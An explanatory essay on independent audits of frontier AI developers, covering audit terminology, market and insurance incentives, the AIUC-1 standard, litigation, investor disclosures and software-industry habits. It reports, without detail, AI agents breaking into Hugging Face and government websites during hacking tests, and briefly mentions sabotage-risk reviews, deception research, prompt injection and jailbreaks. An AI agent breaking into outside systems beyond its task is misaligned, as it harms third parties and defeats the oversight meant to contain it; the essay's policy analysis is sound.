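# Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Developers: Why Companies Might Accept Them and What Would Change

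## What an independent audit of an AI developer is

In an independent audit of an AI developer, qualified outsiders examine evidence that the public cannot see and report whether the company's statements about safety and security are accurate and whether its practices meet a relevant standard. Investors have long depended on such audits of company accounts. The practice is new in AI, where the companies that build the most capable systems have mostly judged the safety of their own work. The proposal to change that took its present form only in January 2026.

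Frontier developers train general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests, so the standard rises as the technology improves. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer unless it greatly extends what the model can do.

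### What developers publish, and who checks it

Frontier developers publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks. It covers which risks the company tests for, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what the company will do when a test finds one. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the model's known risks and the company's tests of it. Both kinds of document vary a good deal in how much they disclose. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the start of 2026, system cards often left out details of method, and Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside assessment without naming the assessors. Frameworks often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high and made vague claims about how well safeguards worked, which left outsiders little to test.

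The developer's own staff do much of the checking behind these documents. They know the systems best, but managers can press a safety team to narrow its tests or approve a system early to meet a launch date. Developers also hire outside specialists, including "red teams", who attack a system as a hostile user would to find its weaknesses. The security firm Irregular, for instance, tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Among non-profits, METR studies how much AI systems can do without human help, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in them.

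In January 2026 most of these outsiders had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers, much as any customer can. In the deepest collaborations, testers also got some internal documents, the model's written-out reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and one staff interview. Testers rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. They depended on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and no developer had to take part.

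An auditor's independence depends on the terms of its work. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual terminology. A company's audit of its own products is a first-party audit, an audit by a customer or a customer's contractor is a second-party audit, and an audit by an ostensibly independent body is a third-party audit. The paper argues that a third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may look at, and has little obligation to act on the findings.

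### Evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

People use these four words loosely, but one example shows how they differ. Suppose a developer writes in its safety framework that "our model weights are protected against theft." The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them effectively has the model, without the controls the company put around it. The claim may well be true, but a reader cannot tell whom the weights are safe from (a careless employee, a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service) or whether the claim also covers the copies that researchers use daily.

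A tester would try to disprove the claim. In a penetration test, a company lets skilled outsiders try to break into its systems as real attackers would, combining small weaknesses until they reach something valuable. The testers then report what they found, how serious it is and how to fix it. A penetration test is a kind of evaluation, a term that covers any measurement or analysis of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Reaching the weights would refute the claim. If the testers spend three weeks without reaching them, the claim becomes more believable, but the result shows only that those people did not get in during that time and under those rules.

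Verification is narrower and means checking whether a particular claim or commitment is true. If the framework also states that only forty employees can copy the weights, a checker can determine whether that is true by comparing the list of accounts with the access logs. This comparison would not show whether forty is too many.

An auditor uses both kinds of work, but first establishes what "protected" means and whether the standard is the company's own policy, the law, or good industry practice. The auditor then gathers evidence. This might include reading earlier penetration-test reports and checking whether anyone fixed the faults they listed, going through incident records and the minutes of meetings where executives weighed security against speed, and interviewing the engineers who handle the weights. A careful auditor also looks for what the company left out, such as a forgotten copy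 of the weights on an old server. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and regard it as the core difficulty at high levels of confidence. Finally, the auditor writes a report that gives the scope, the conclusion, the reasoning, and the conditions under which the conclusion holds, since a move to a new data centre could make it out of date within days.

Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit report gives readers, such as insurers or government buyers, who cannot check the developer's systems themselves. The auditor's access and independence limit how much assurance the report can provide.

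*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as covering standards as well as claims. If auditors checked only claims, a company would be safest claiming almost nothing, and a developer that promised only to have "thought about safety" before a release could easily pass. The definition also covers the whole company, because testing a model doesn't show who could steal it, and because a model used only internally can still do harm. An audit cannot supply the standards or the incentive to meet them. Those have to come from elsewhere, and where they are weak, even an honest auditor will certify weak practices.

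### Why publishing more is not enough

Companies cannot safely publish everything outsiders would need to judge them. A full public account of how a company guards its model weights would be most useful to a thief, and details of how safeguards catch a user who wants help with a weapon could help that user evade them. Developers already withhold some of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats for this reason. Full publication could also expose customer data and trade secrets. Examining public products more closely would not be enough either, because a developer may keep a dangerous system for internal use or offer it only to selected customers.

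Much of what companies could safely publish would still need an expert reader. A score on a safety test means little unless the reader knows the exact conditions of the test, whether the questions had leaked into the model's training data, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the result carries over to real use. Even then, the reader cannot see whether someone softened or dropped an unwelcome finding. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. The public has no such access, so it is even less able to judge what companies publish.

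An auditor can read a developer's confidential material and publish only the conclusion. It can also check what the developer has removed from its public documents. METR, for example, has reviewed the unredacted version of one developer's safety document, which allowed it to state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

Brundage and colleagues hold that developers could and should publish more than they do, and that legitimate reasons for secrecy fall well short of explaining all the gaps in current reports. They also cite analyses that found that the quality of reporting is declining. Publication and audits depend on each other, since public claims give an auditor something specific to check. An audit still requires trust, but in the auditor rather than the company, which is a gain only if the auditor has less reason to distort the truth.

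### How the proposal took shape

The idea is older than the current generation of AI systems. In April 2020, 59 researchers, many of them at universities and some at OpenAI and Google, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report on how developers could prove that they were keeping their commitments. More than 80 AI organisations had by then issued statements of ethical principle, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether anyone followed them. The report suggested that developers make "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. It compared this to air travel, where passengers rely on laws, technologies and institutions for their safety rather than on the manufacturer's publicity.

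Third-party auditing was one of ten mechanisms in the 2020 report. The report accepted that developers had good reasons to keep some information private, but raised the concern that the same reasons could tempt them to avoid scrutiny. An auditor with privileged and secure access seemed to address both concerns. The report left most other details open. The auditor might be a body with government powers of sanction, several agencies within a government, or a private expert organisation, or a company might even audit itself and publish part of the result. The report noted that there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems and that somebody would have to bear the cost, so it recommended only a task force to research how to conduct and fund such audits.

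Two years later, Raji and her co-authors examined audits of algorithms in general, such as those that screen job applicants or recognise faces. They began from the observation that outsiders had made many of the most striking discoveries of harm. For example, the US government's standards institute, NIST, regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began to measure them only after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Yet Raji and her co-authors observed that the laws then under discussion concentrated on audits that companies would commission, pay for and control.

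They compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, from nursing homes to organic food, and found that the schemes differed widely in who chose the auditor, what the auditor could see and what had to happen after the audit. In every scheme the auditor had some way to get confidential information, which outside examiners of AI mostly lacked. They argued that without carefully designed audit institutions, audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable, and that a good result could even help a company deflect scrutiny. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, for example, advertised a perfect accuracy score by a civil liberties group's method while it faced legal action over how it had gathered its photographs.

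*Frontier AI Auditing* brought these two lines together in January 2026 and applied them to frontier AI companies. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 report and worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that AI companies "kind of write their own rules." On 15 January he announced a non-profit to promote independent audits, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI is a think tank and does not intend to become a large audit firm, though in *The Launch of AVERI* Brundage mentions plans for some pilot audits.

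The paper is advocacy, and some of its authors have a stake in the outcome. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI developers; UL Solutions, a product-testing company; and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that also funds AVERI. Their stake is a good reason to look for support from people who would gain nothing from a market in audits, though it doesn't justify dismissing the argument.

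The paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels, four grades of confidence in an audit, said that by its definition frontier AI auditing did not yet exist. The closest it found was work such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which it counted among the first audits at the lowest level. Since then, three US states have laid a foundation for outside audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and OpenAI has backed a measure that would make audits compulsory, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will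 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that it sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

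## Why a developer might agree to be audited

An outside audit takes money and staff time and requires a developer to give up some secrecy, so a company that agrees to one without being legally required to must expect something in return. Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor may find faults before they cause expensive incidents, and that a good report can reassure hesitant businesses and government agencies, serve as evidence in court, and help the company stand out when customers compare suppliers. Insurers, investors, competitors and legislators give companies further reasons to agree. Several of these reasons exist because a careful company cannot easily prove that it is careful.

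### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof described this difficulty in *The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper about used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The seller knows whether a car is sound, but the buyer does not. The buyer therefore offers what an average car is worth, and owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price. When those cars leave the market, the average quality falls, so buyers offer less and more of the better cars leave.

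The same can happen with AI. Suppose half of developers are careful and half are careless. A careful developer's product is worth 100 to buyers and costs 80 to make, while a careless developer's product is worth 40. Buyers who cannot tell them apart pay the average, 70, so a careful developer loses 10 on every sale and must eventually leave the market or stop being careful. Once only careless developers remain, buyers pay 40, although they would have paid more than 80 for a careful developer's product.

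If a reliable audit becomes available for 10, careful developers pass it and sell at 100. They keep 90 after paying for it, which leaves a profit of 10 after their other costs. Careless developers don't apply because they would fail.

The result changes if the audit is lax. If careless developers also apply and pass half the time, then out of 100 developers of each kind, 100 careful and 50 careless ones hold a certificate. The average certified product is worth (100 × 100 + 50 × 40) ÷ 150 = 80, so buyers pay 80. The careful developer keeps 70 after the fee, the same as it got with no audit.

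| | Price of a careful product | Left after the audit fee | Profit after costs of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 70 | 70 | −10 |
| Reliable audit | 100 | 90 | +10 |
| Careless developers pass half the time | 80 | 70 | −10 |

With these numbers, careful developers no longer profit from the audit once careless ones pass more than one time in five. If careless developers pass less than one time in six, they have no reason to apply, because the chance of raising their price from 40 to 100 is too small to justify a fee of 10. A strict auditor might therefore fail very few companies, so a high pass rate alone wouldn't prove that the audit was weak.

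A used car's quality is set before it reaches the market, but a developer decides how much to spend on safety, so careful AI companies are likely to become less careful rather than close. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that responsible developers bear higher safety costs while less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense." They also expect audits to save buyers work, since a hospital or a small bank could rely on one shared assessment instead of doing its own evaluation of a frontier model.

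A large gap in this argument is its assumption that buyers care about what the auditor checks. A bank that rents a model will pay to know that the model won't leak customer records or delete files. It has much less reason to pay extra for proof that the developer guards its weights against theft, or that the model won't help a stranger build a weapon, because other people would bear most of that harm. Ordinary customers could therefore sustain a market for audits of reliability and data security while nobody pays for audits of the gravest risks.

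### When refusing an audit counts against a company

A reliable audit also affects developers that never apply for one. In the worked example, buyers know that a careful developer would gain from a certificate, so they take the lack of one as a sign of carelessness and pay only 40.

The inference still works when there are many grades of quality. Imagine five developers whose products are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and a free audit that reveals the exact value. Without audits, buyers pay the average, 60, so the best developer gets audited and charges 100. The average of the other four is 50, so the second-best gets audited too, and then the third and the fourth. Only the worst developer has nothing to gain from an audit, so buyers can infer that a developer that refuses is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. A fee can stop it early. If the audit costs 10, the developer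 whose product is worth 40 would keep 30 after paying, the same as it would get without an audit, because the last two products are worth 30 on average. Both developers can then refuse, and buyers cannot tell which is which.

Buyers learn little from a developer's refusal to be audited if few of them ask for an audit, if they don't trust the auditor, or if almost no developer has an audit, as was the case at the start of 2026. The White House pledge could change that last condition, since a signatory that has hired no auditor by January will have to explain why. But the pledge does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. If so, buyers would face the same problem as with the lax audit in the worked example, where a certificate is worth less than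 a careful company needs. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from stricter definitions, though that doesn't make her wrong about the missing definition.

Buyer preference can lead companies to accept outside testing. Companies pay for the Underwriters Laboratories mark where buyers avoid products that lack it. Buyers of frontier models do not yet appear to avoid unaudited models in the same way.

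### Insurance and the AIUC-1 standard

Insurers have much the same problem as buyers. An insurer that cannot tell careful companies from careless ones has to either refuse to cover them or charge them all an average premium, which is more than careful companies should have to pay.

Many insurers are choosing not to cover AI risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers were preparing to exclude it. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through two common types of business insurance, general liability (which pays for injury and damage to others) and errors and omissions (which pays for mistakes in professional work). Lucas added that most policyholders had not checked whether they were still covered. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat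 from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the retreat threatens AI's spread through the economy and proposes four policy changes to build a working insurance market.

A good audit doesn't help a company get cover if its insurer excludes everything that involves AI, but it is worth as much as the cover if the insurer will lift the exclusion for companies that pass. Brundage and colleagues hope for the second outcome. In their view, audits would give insurers the standardised data they need to cover frontier developers, and would also let them offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models.

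The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has built a business on this idea. When it emerged in 2025, it planned to offer standards, audits and liability cover together. Co-founder Rune Kvist compared AI with cars, telling Fortune (2025), "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies."

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out tasks with little supervision. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover dangers that older certificates miss, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. An accredited auditor collects evidence and writes a report each year, and AIUC repeats the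 technical tests every quarter.

Companies have begun to use the AIUC-1 certificate. After AIUC-1 testing with more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, the voice company ElevenLabs obtained the first insurance policy that depends on the certificate (Insurtech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its agent products had earned the certificate after more than 900 tests. In October the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, joined AIUC to offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, a report on a service company's general controls that many business customers already request. The two bodies describe the combination as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

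The AICPA's involvement gives AIUC-1 a respectable partner, but the standard has weaknesses. AIUC writes it, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Vendors choose their own auditor and, because the standard does not define "AI agent", also decide which agent to submit. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and got inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear losses on agents they wrongly certified. This is a real safeguard that ordinary auditors lack, but it covers only the losses AIUC insures, which may be just part of the harm an agent can do. Buyers also need to know how often careless vendors pass, and they can't learn that from a count of 900 or 5,000 tests.

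ElevenLabs and KPMG obtained certificates for agent products, a smaller step than an audit of a frontier developer. Pressure to be audited might still reach frontier developers through the companies that build on their models. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too, so an insurer that covers thousands of these companies would have reason to ask about the few models they use.

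Insurance gives developers little incentive to prevent the worst disasters. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Its insurance had already failed to cover the full amount of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Victims bear any loss beyond the policy's limit and the company's assets, and a premium gives the developer no reason to prevent that loss. Insurance can therefore reward developers for audits that reduce frequent, moderate losses, but much less for audits that reduce the chance of a disaster.

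### Government buyers and the courts

If other buyers don't ask for audits, a government can still make an audit a condition of every contract it signs. Because it buys on a large scale, one rule can change what all suppliers do. If one frontier developer accepts, its rivals must follow or give up government contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend such conditions, with the strictest for health and defence. They also want governments to require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, which would combine the incentives from contracts and insurance.

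This is a recommendation, and its force would depend on whether the government was willing to forgo models from companies without a satisfactory audit. Only a handful of companies make frontier models. If none of them had such an audit, they would know that an agency that wanted the best model would be tempted to waive the rule.

An audit can also help a company defend itself against a negligence claim. The person suing must generally show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and nobody has settled what that means for frontier AI. With a record created before any harm occurs, the company can show that it followed a recognised practice of independent assessment, rather than reconstruct its reasoning years later.

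American courts treat an industry's usual practices as evidence of reasonable care, but following them does not always protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable after barges sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios either. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for refusing an audit even while refusal is common, and the risk could grow once its competitors have accepted audits.

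Developers already face legal risk over their safeguards. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

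An audit before July could have helped either OpenAI or California. If a competent auditor had examined OpenAI's test environment and found it sound, the company could now argue that it had taken reasonable care. If the auditor had warned that the agents might escape and OpenAI had done nothing, that warning would now be California's strongest evidence. Legal exposure therefore gives companies a reason to accept an audit if they expect a good report or intend to act on a bad one, and a reason to refuse otherwise.

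### Investors

Investors also cannot inspect what they are buying. They could learn from an audit whether a developer is likely to suffer an accident, a lawsuit or the theft of its main asset, and companies that did well in audits should be able to raise money more cheaply.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering, is the fullest account of these dangers that a frontier developer has given to investors. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250. Anthropic's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with Meta's 15,600 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Alongside more usual warnings, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic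 or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

One can take these warnings at face value, since Anthropic has long said that AI is dangerous, and a prospectus is a more serious place to say it than an essay. As The State of AI observes, risk factors are legal statements to prospective investors, and the company can be liable for them. That liability is also a reason to doubt that the warnings reveal much. A company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue for hiding it, so its lawyers will tend to list everything. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that Anthropic had played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly, to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

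On either reading, the warnings cannot replace an audit. A careless developer could publish the same 93 pages at the same cost, so the warnings don't help an investor tell careful developers from careless ones.

Investors have so far given little weight to whether a developer has been audited. In September, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gathered reports that Anthropic saw a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Neither company needed a mature audit to attract interest on that scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may reflect real caution, the difficulty of writing a prospectus during a run of safety failures, or both. Whatever the reason, a company's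 duties to public shareholders appear to influence it more than the wishes of private ones.

### Finding faults early

The simplest reason for a developer to accept an audit is to find problems its own staff have missed. People who have worked together for years can share blind spots, and an auditor who has seen several developers can recognise a weakness that one company considers normal. Brundage and colleagues add that developers may fix problems earlier if they expect a review. The money at stake can be large. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

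Finding faults is a good reason to hire outsiders but a poor reason to let them publish. A company can get most of the benefit from private testers who report only to management, and a developer that cared only about finding faults would choose that arrangement because it carries no risk of public embarrassment.

Sometimes the company already knows about the problem. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. They might have ignored another private warning as well. An independent auditor would have added something only by taking the finding to the public or to people who could overrule those executives, such as the board. Shareholders might want an auditor to do that even if the chief executive does not.

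### Reassurance between rivals

Developers often say they would take more care if they could be sure their rivals would too. An audit could supply that assurance without giving away anyone's secrets.

Whether an audit is enough to make developers careful depends on what a company gains by cheating. Suppose two developers would each earn 3 if both were careful and 1 if both were careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and its careless rival earns 2. Each company then does best to be careful when the other is careful (3 beats 2) and careless when the other is careless (1 beats 0). Fear that the other will be careless can keep both careless, and an audit that removes this fear solves the problem. Now suppose the careless rival earns 4 instead of 2. Each company then does better by being careless whatever the other does, so proof that its competitor is careful gives it no reason to be careful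 too. In this case an audit helps only if there is a penalty for failing it.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) collects proposals of this sort that several heads of AI companies made in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside teams with "employee-like access" who could check whether companies kept their safety commitments. Elon Musk wanted the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to do such testing.

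These men have reason to worry about one another. Brundage and colleagues recall that the Three Mile Island accident set back the whole nuclear industry, including its safer plants, and Anthropic's prospectus lists a serious incident at any frontier developer among the risks to its own business. But under Musk's plan the testers would be rivals, not independent third parties, and each company would get an early look at the others' products. A competitor's testers might exaggerate faults, or companies that needed one another's approval might agree to be lenient.

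The prospectus suggests that the harsher version of the game is closer to the truth. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators regardless of what others do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A company in that position gains from knowing what its competitors are doing, but that knowledge alone wouldn't let it slow down. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix what they find.

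### Shaping the rules, or forestalling them

Companies may also accept audits because they expect regulation. A voluntary audit can make a law seem unnecessary, and a company that supports a law early has more say in what goes into it.

The White House accord of September 2026 shows how a voluntary promise can take the place of a rule. Basu described it as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of safety failures. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, treated it as an accomplishment in itself. A company could sign the accord as a first step, as Amodei did, and still help Sacks's case against legislation.

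OpenAI has gone further than the accord. At a meeting with members of Congress on 15 September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported the parts of the FRONTIER Act that would make outside audits compulsory for the largest developers. CBS News called this the company's first endorsement of such a federal mandate. Lehane had given the reasons six days earlier in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), where he wrote that AI was advancing quickly, that frontier developers still largely set their own rules, and that technical leadership would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to use it. He also endorsed four California bills, two of them on independent assessors and auditors, and acknowledged that OpenAI "did not endorse" some of them "in the past".

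OpenAI may sincerely have changed its mind after its own agents broke into another company in July and its models improved sharply. The commercial part of Lehane's argument is plausible too. American aviation leaders backed federal safety rules in 1926 because they believed that aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without them. Lehane also wants the duties to fall on a handful of well-funded developers and to spare start-ups, which doesn't fit the common suspicion that large companies seek regulation to crush small ones.

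Other facts suggest a more strategic motive. OpenAI's policy agenda says that a comprehensive federal framework should override state laws on the same risks. One federal audit requirement might then replace several state ones, and OpenAI would gain if the federal version were milder. In its markup of the company's blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that the government evaluator could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. OpenAI now says that it supported that act. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, welcomed its proposals on auditing and said he hoped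 they would replace attacks on politicians who were "pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

Both readings can be true of a company with thousands of employees. The motive matters less to the case for audits than the terms do. A company that wants a weak law will support audits in general but oppose giving auditors particular powers, such as choosing what to examine or publishing a bad result. OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, so its position on the details will be more informative than the endorsement.

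Anthropic has also supported compulsory audits, including those in SB 315, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed. Its support fits both its long-standing warnings about AI and its commercial interest. A company that already plans to admit outside evaluators loses little from a law that requires them, and it gains if its competitors have to pay the same costs. In late November, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). The delay is better evidence of sincerity than support for a bill, because it costs money in a way that such support does not. It could also let rivals that keep training get ahead, which gives Anthropic a strong commercial reason to want the same checks on everyone.

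## How software companies check their own work, and their objections to audit

Frontier developers hire heavily from the software industry and sell their models much as other companies sell software. Software companies normally test their own products, release them without waiting for an outsider's approval, and fix the faults that customers and attackers find later. These habits suited products whose faults were mostly easy to fix, and they help explain why frontier developers had mostly not accepted audits by 2026, despite having many reasons to do so.

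### Release first, repair later

When companies sold software on disks, a serious fault could mean posting a new disk to every customer. Companies can now send repairs over the internet at little cost. Microsoft has issued security fixes on a fixed day each month since 2003, and large websites change their code many times a day. An engineer can send a new version to 1% of users, watch for errors and restore the old version within minutes. Early release also exposes faults that a test team would never think to look for, because thousands of people use the product in ways its makers did not expect.

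A company can reasonably skip an outside review on these terms. Suppose a review costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of catching a serious fault before release. If the fault would cost $2 million to fix afterwards, the review saves $200,000 on average, which is less than its price. If the fault would do $1 billion of damage, the review saves $100 million on average and is well worth its price. But the company might still skip it if it would have to pay for only $5 million of that damage, because its own average saving would be $500,000, half the cost of the review.

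### Disclaimers, signatures and secrecy

Software companies have long used their licences to limit their liability. Under American law, most sales of goods carry an unwritten promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use. A seller can cancel this promise only in conspicuous writing, which is why so many licences print their disclaimers in capital letters. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's terms also use capital letters to disclaim any warranty of accuracy, reliability or security, among other things.

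Software companies have a decent argument for disclaiming liability in their licences. The maker of a spreadsheet cannot know whether a customer will use it for a shopping list or for a hospital's drug doses, and a price that covered the second use would be far too high for the first. Customers who need more protection can bargain for it, buy insurance or choose another product. But if a criminal uses an AI model to empty someone's bank account, the victim had none of those choices. She never agreed to the licence, so it doesn't bind her, but she would still have to prove in court that the developer was careless.

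Software also has no equivalent of the engineer who signs off on a bridge. A licensed engineer who approves bad plans can lose the right to practise, which gives her a strong reason to refuse when an employer wants her to sign quickly. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed licences for software engineers because it considered them premature and unlikely to make software better. American engineering examiners introduced a software licensing exam in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The lack of licensing matters little for most programs, but at a frontier developer it means that a safety lead who refuses to approve a model has no professional body to support her and can lose her job for refusing.

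Software companies' secrecy also has an ordinary origin. Anyone can copy code in seconds, so companies make employees and contractors sign confidentiality agreements and forbid customers to reverse-engineer products. Oracle and some other database companies even barred customers from publishing speed tests without permission. They had some reason to fear incompetent or rigged comparisons, and customers could still judge the product by using it.

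AI companies carried these restrictions over to safety testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had uncovered faults in their models. That included jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The companies wanted to prevent misuse, but a researcher testing whether a model will help someone make a weapon has to ask it much the same questions as a person who wants the weapon.

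### Where the reasoning fails

The case for early release holds only if somebody notices the harm quickly and the company can undo it. A developer can withdraw a model in minutes, but it cannot take back weights a thief has copied or instructions a user has saved.

Repairs to a model are also less dependable than repairs to ordinary software. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines of a program and change them, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights. After training a model to refuse a dangerous request, a developer may find that it still answers a reworded version. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, notes that such training often changes a model only superficially and leaves its harmful abilities accessible.

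AI systems can cause harm before they are released. In September 2026, AI companies disclosed new cases in which agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Waiting for customers to report faults doesn't protect these victims, because they aren't customers and the product is still being tested.

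Most faults in AI products are still familiar ones, such as a wrong answer or a broken button, and developers can fix those without an auditor. The old argument against audits fails for the few faults that could do severe or permanent damage.

### How security researchers went from lawsuits to rewards

Companies once treated people who looked for security holes in their products as enemies. In 2001 the American recording industry's trade association warned Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, that he could face legal action if he presented his team's work on defeating a music-protection system. The team withdrew its paper from the conference. Four years later Cisco sued Michael Lynn, a researcher who had shown an audience how to attack the company's routers.

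Two American laws made such threats credible, and both still apply to AI. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical lock on copyrighted material. A company might use either law against a researcher who probed its product without permission.

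Researchers could also threaten to publish a flaw without warning, which embarrassed the company but showed criminals how to attack its customers. Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise. The researcher reports the flaw privately, the company gets an agreed time to fix it, usually 90 days, and the researcher may then publish. Without a deadline, the company could put off the fix indefinitely. When a flaw affects several companies' products, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report between them.

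Some companies also began to pay people who reported faults in their software, an arrangement now known as a bug bounty. Netscape offered rewards for faults in its web browser in 1995, while Microsoft did not offer bounties until 2013. In 2016 the US Department of Defense invited hackers to attack some of its public websites and paid about $75,000 for 138 valid reports. According to research reviewed in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), bounties bring in more reports, often for less than a company would spend to find the same faults itself.

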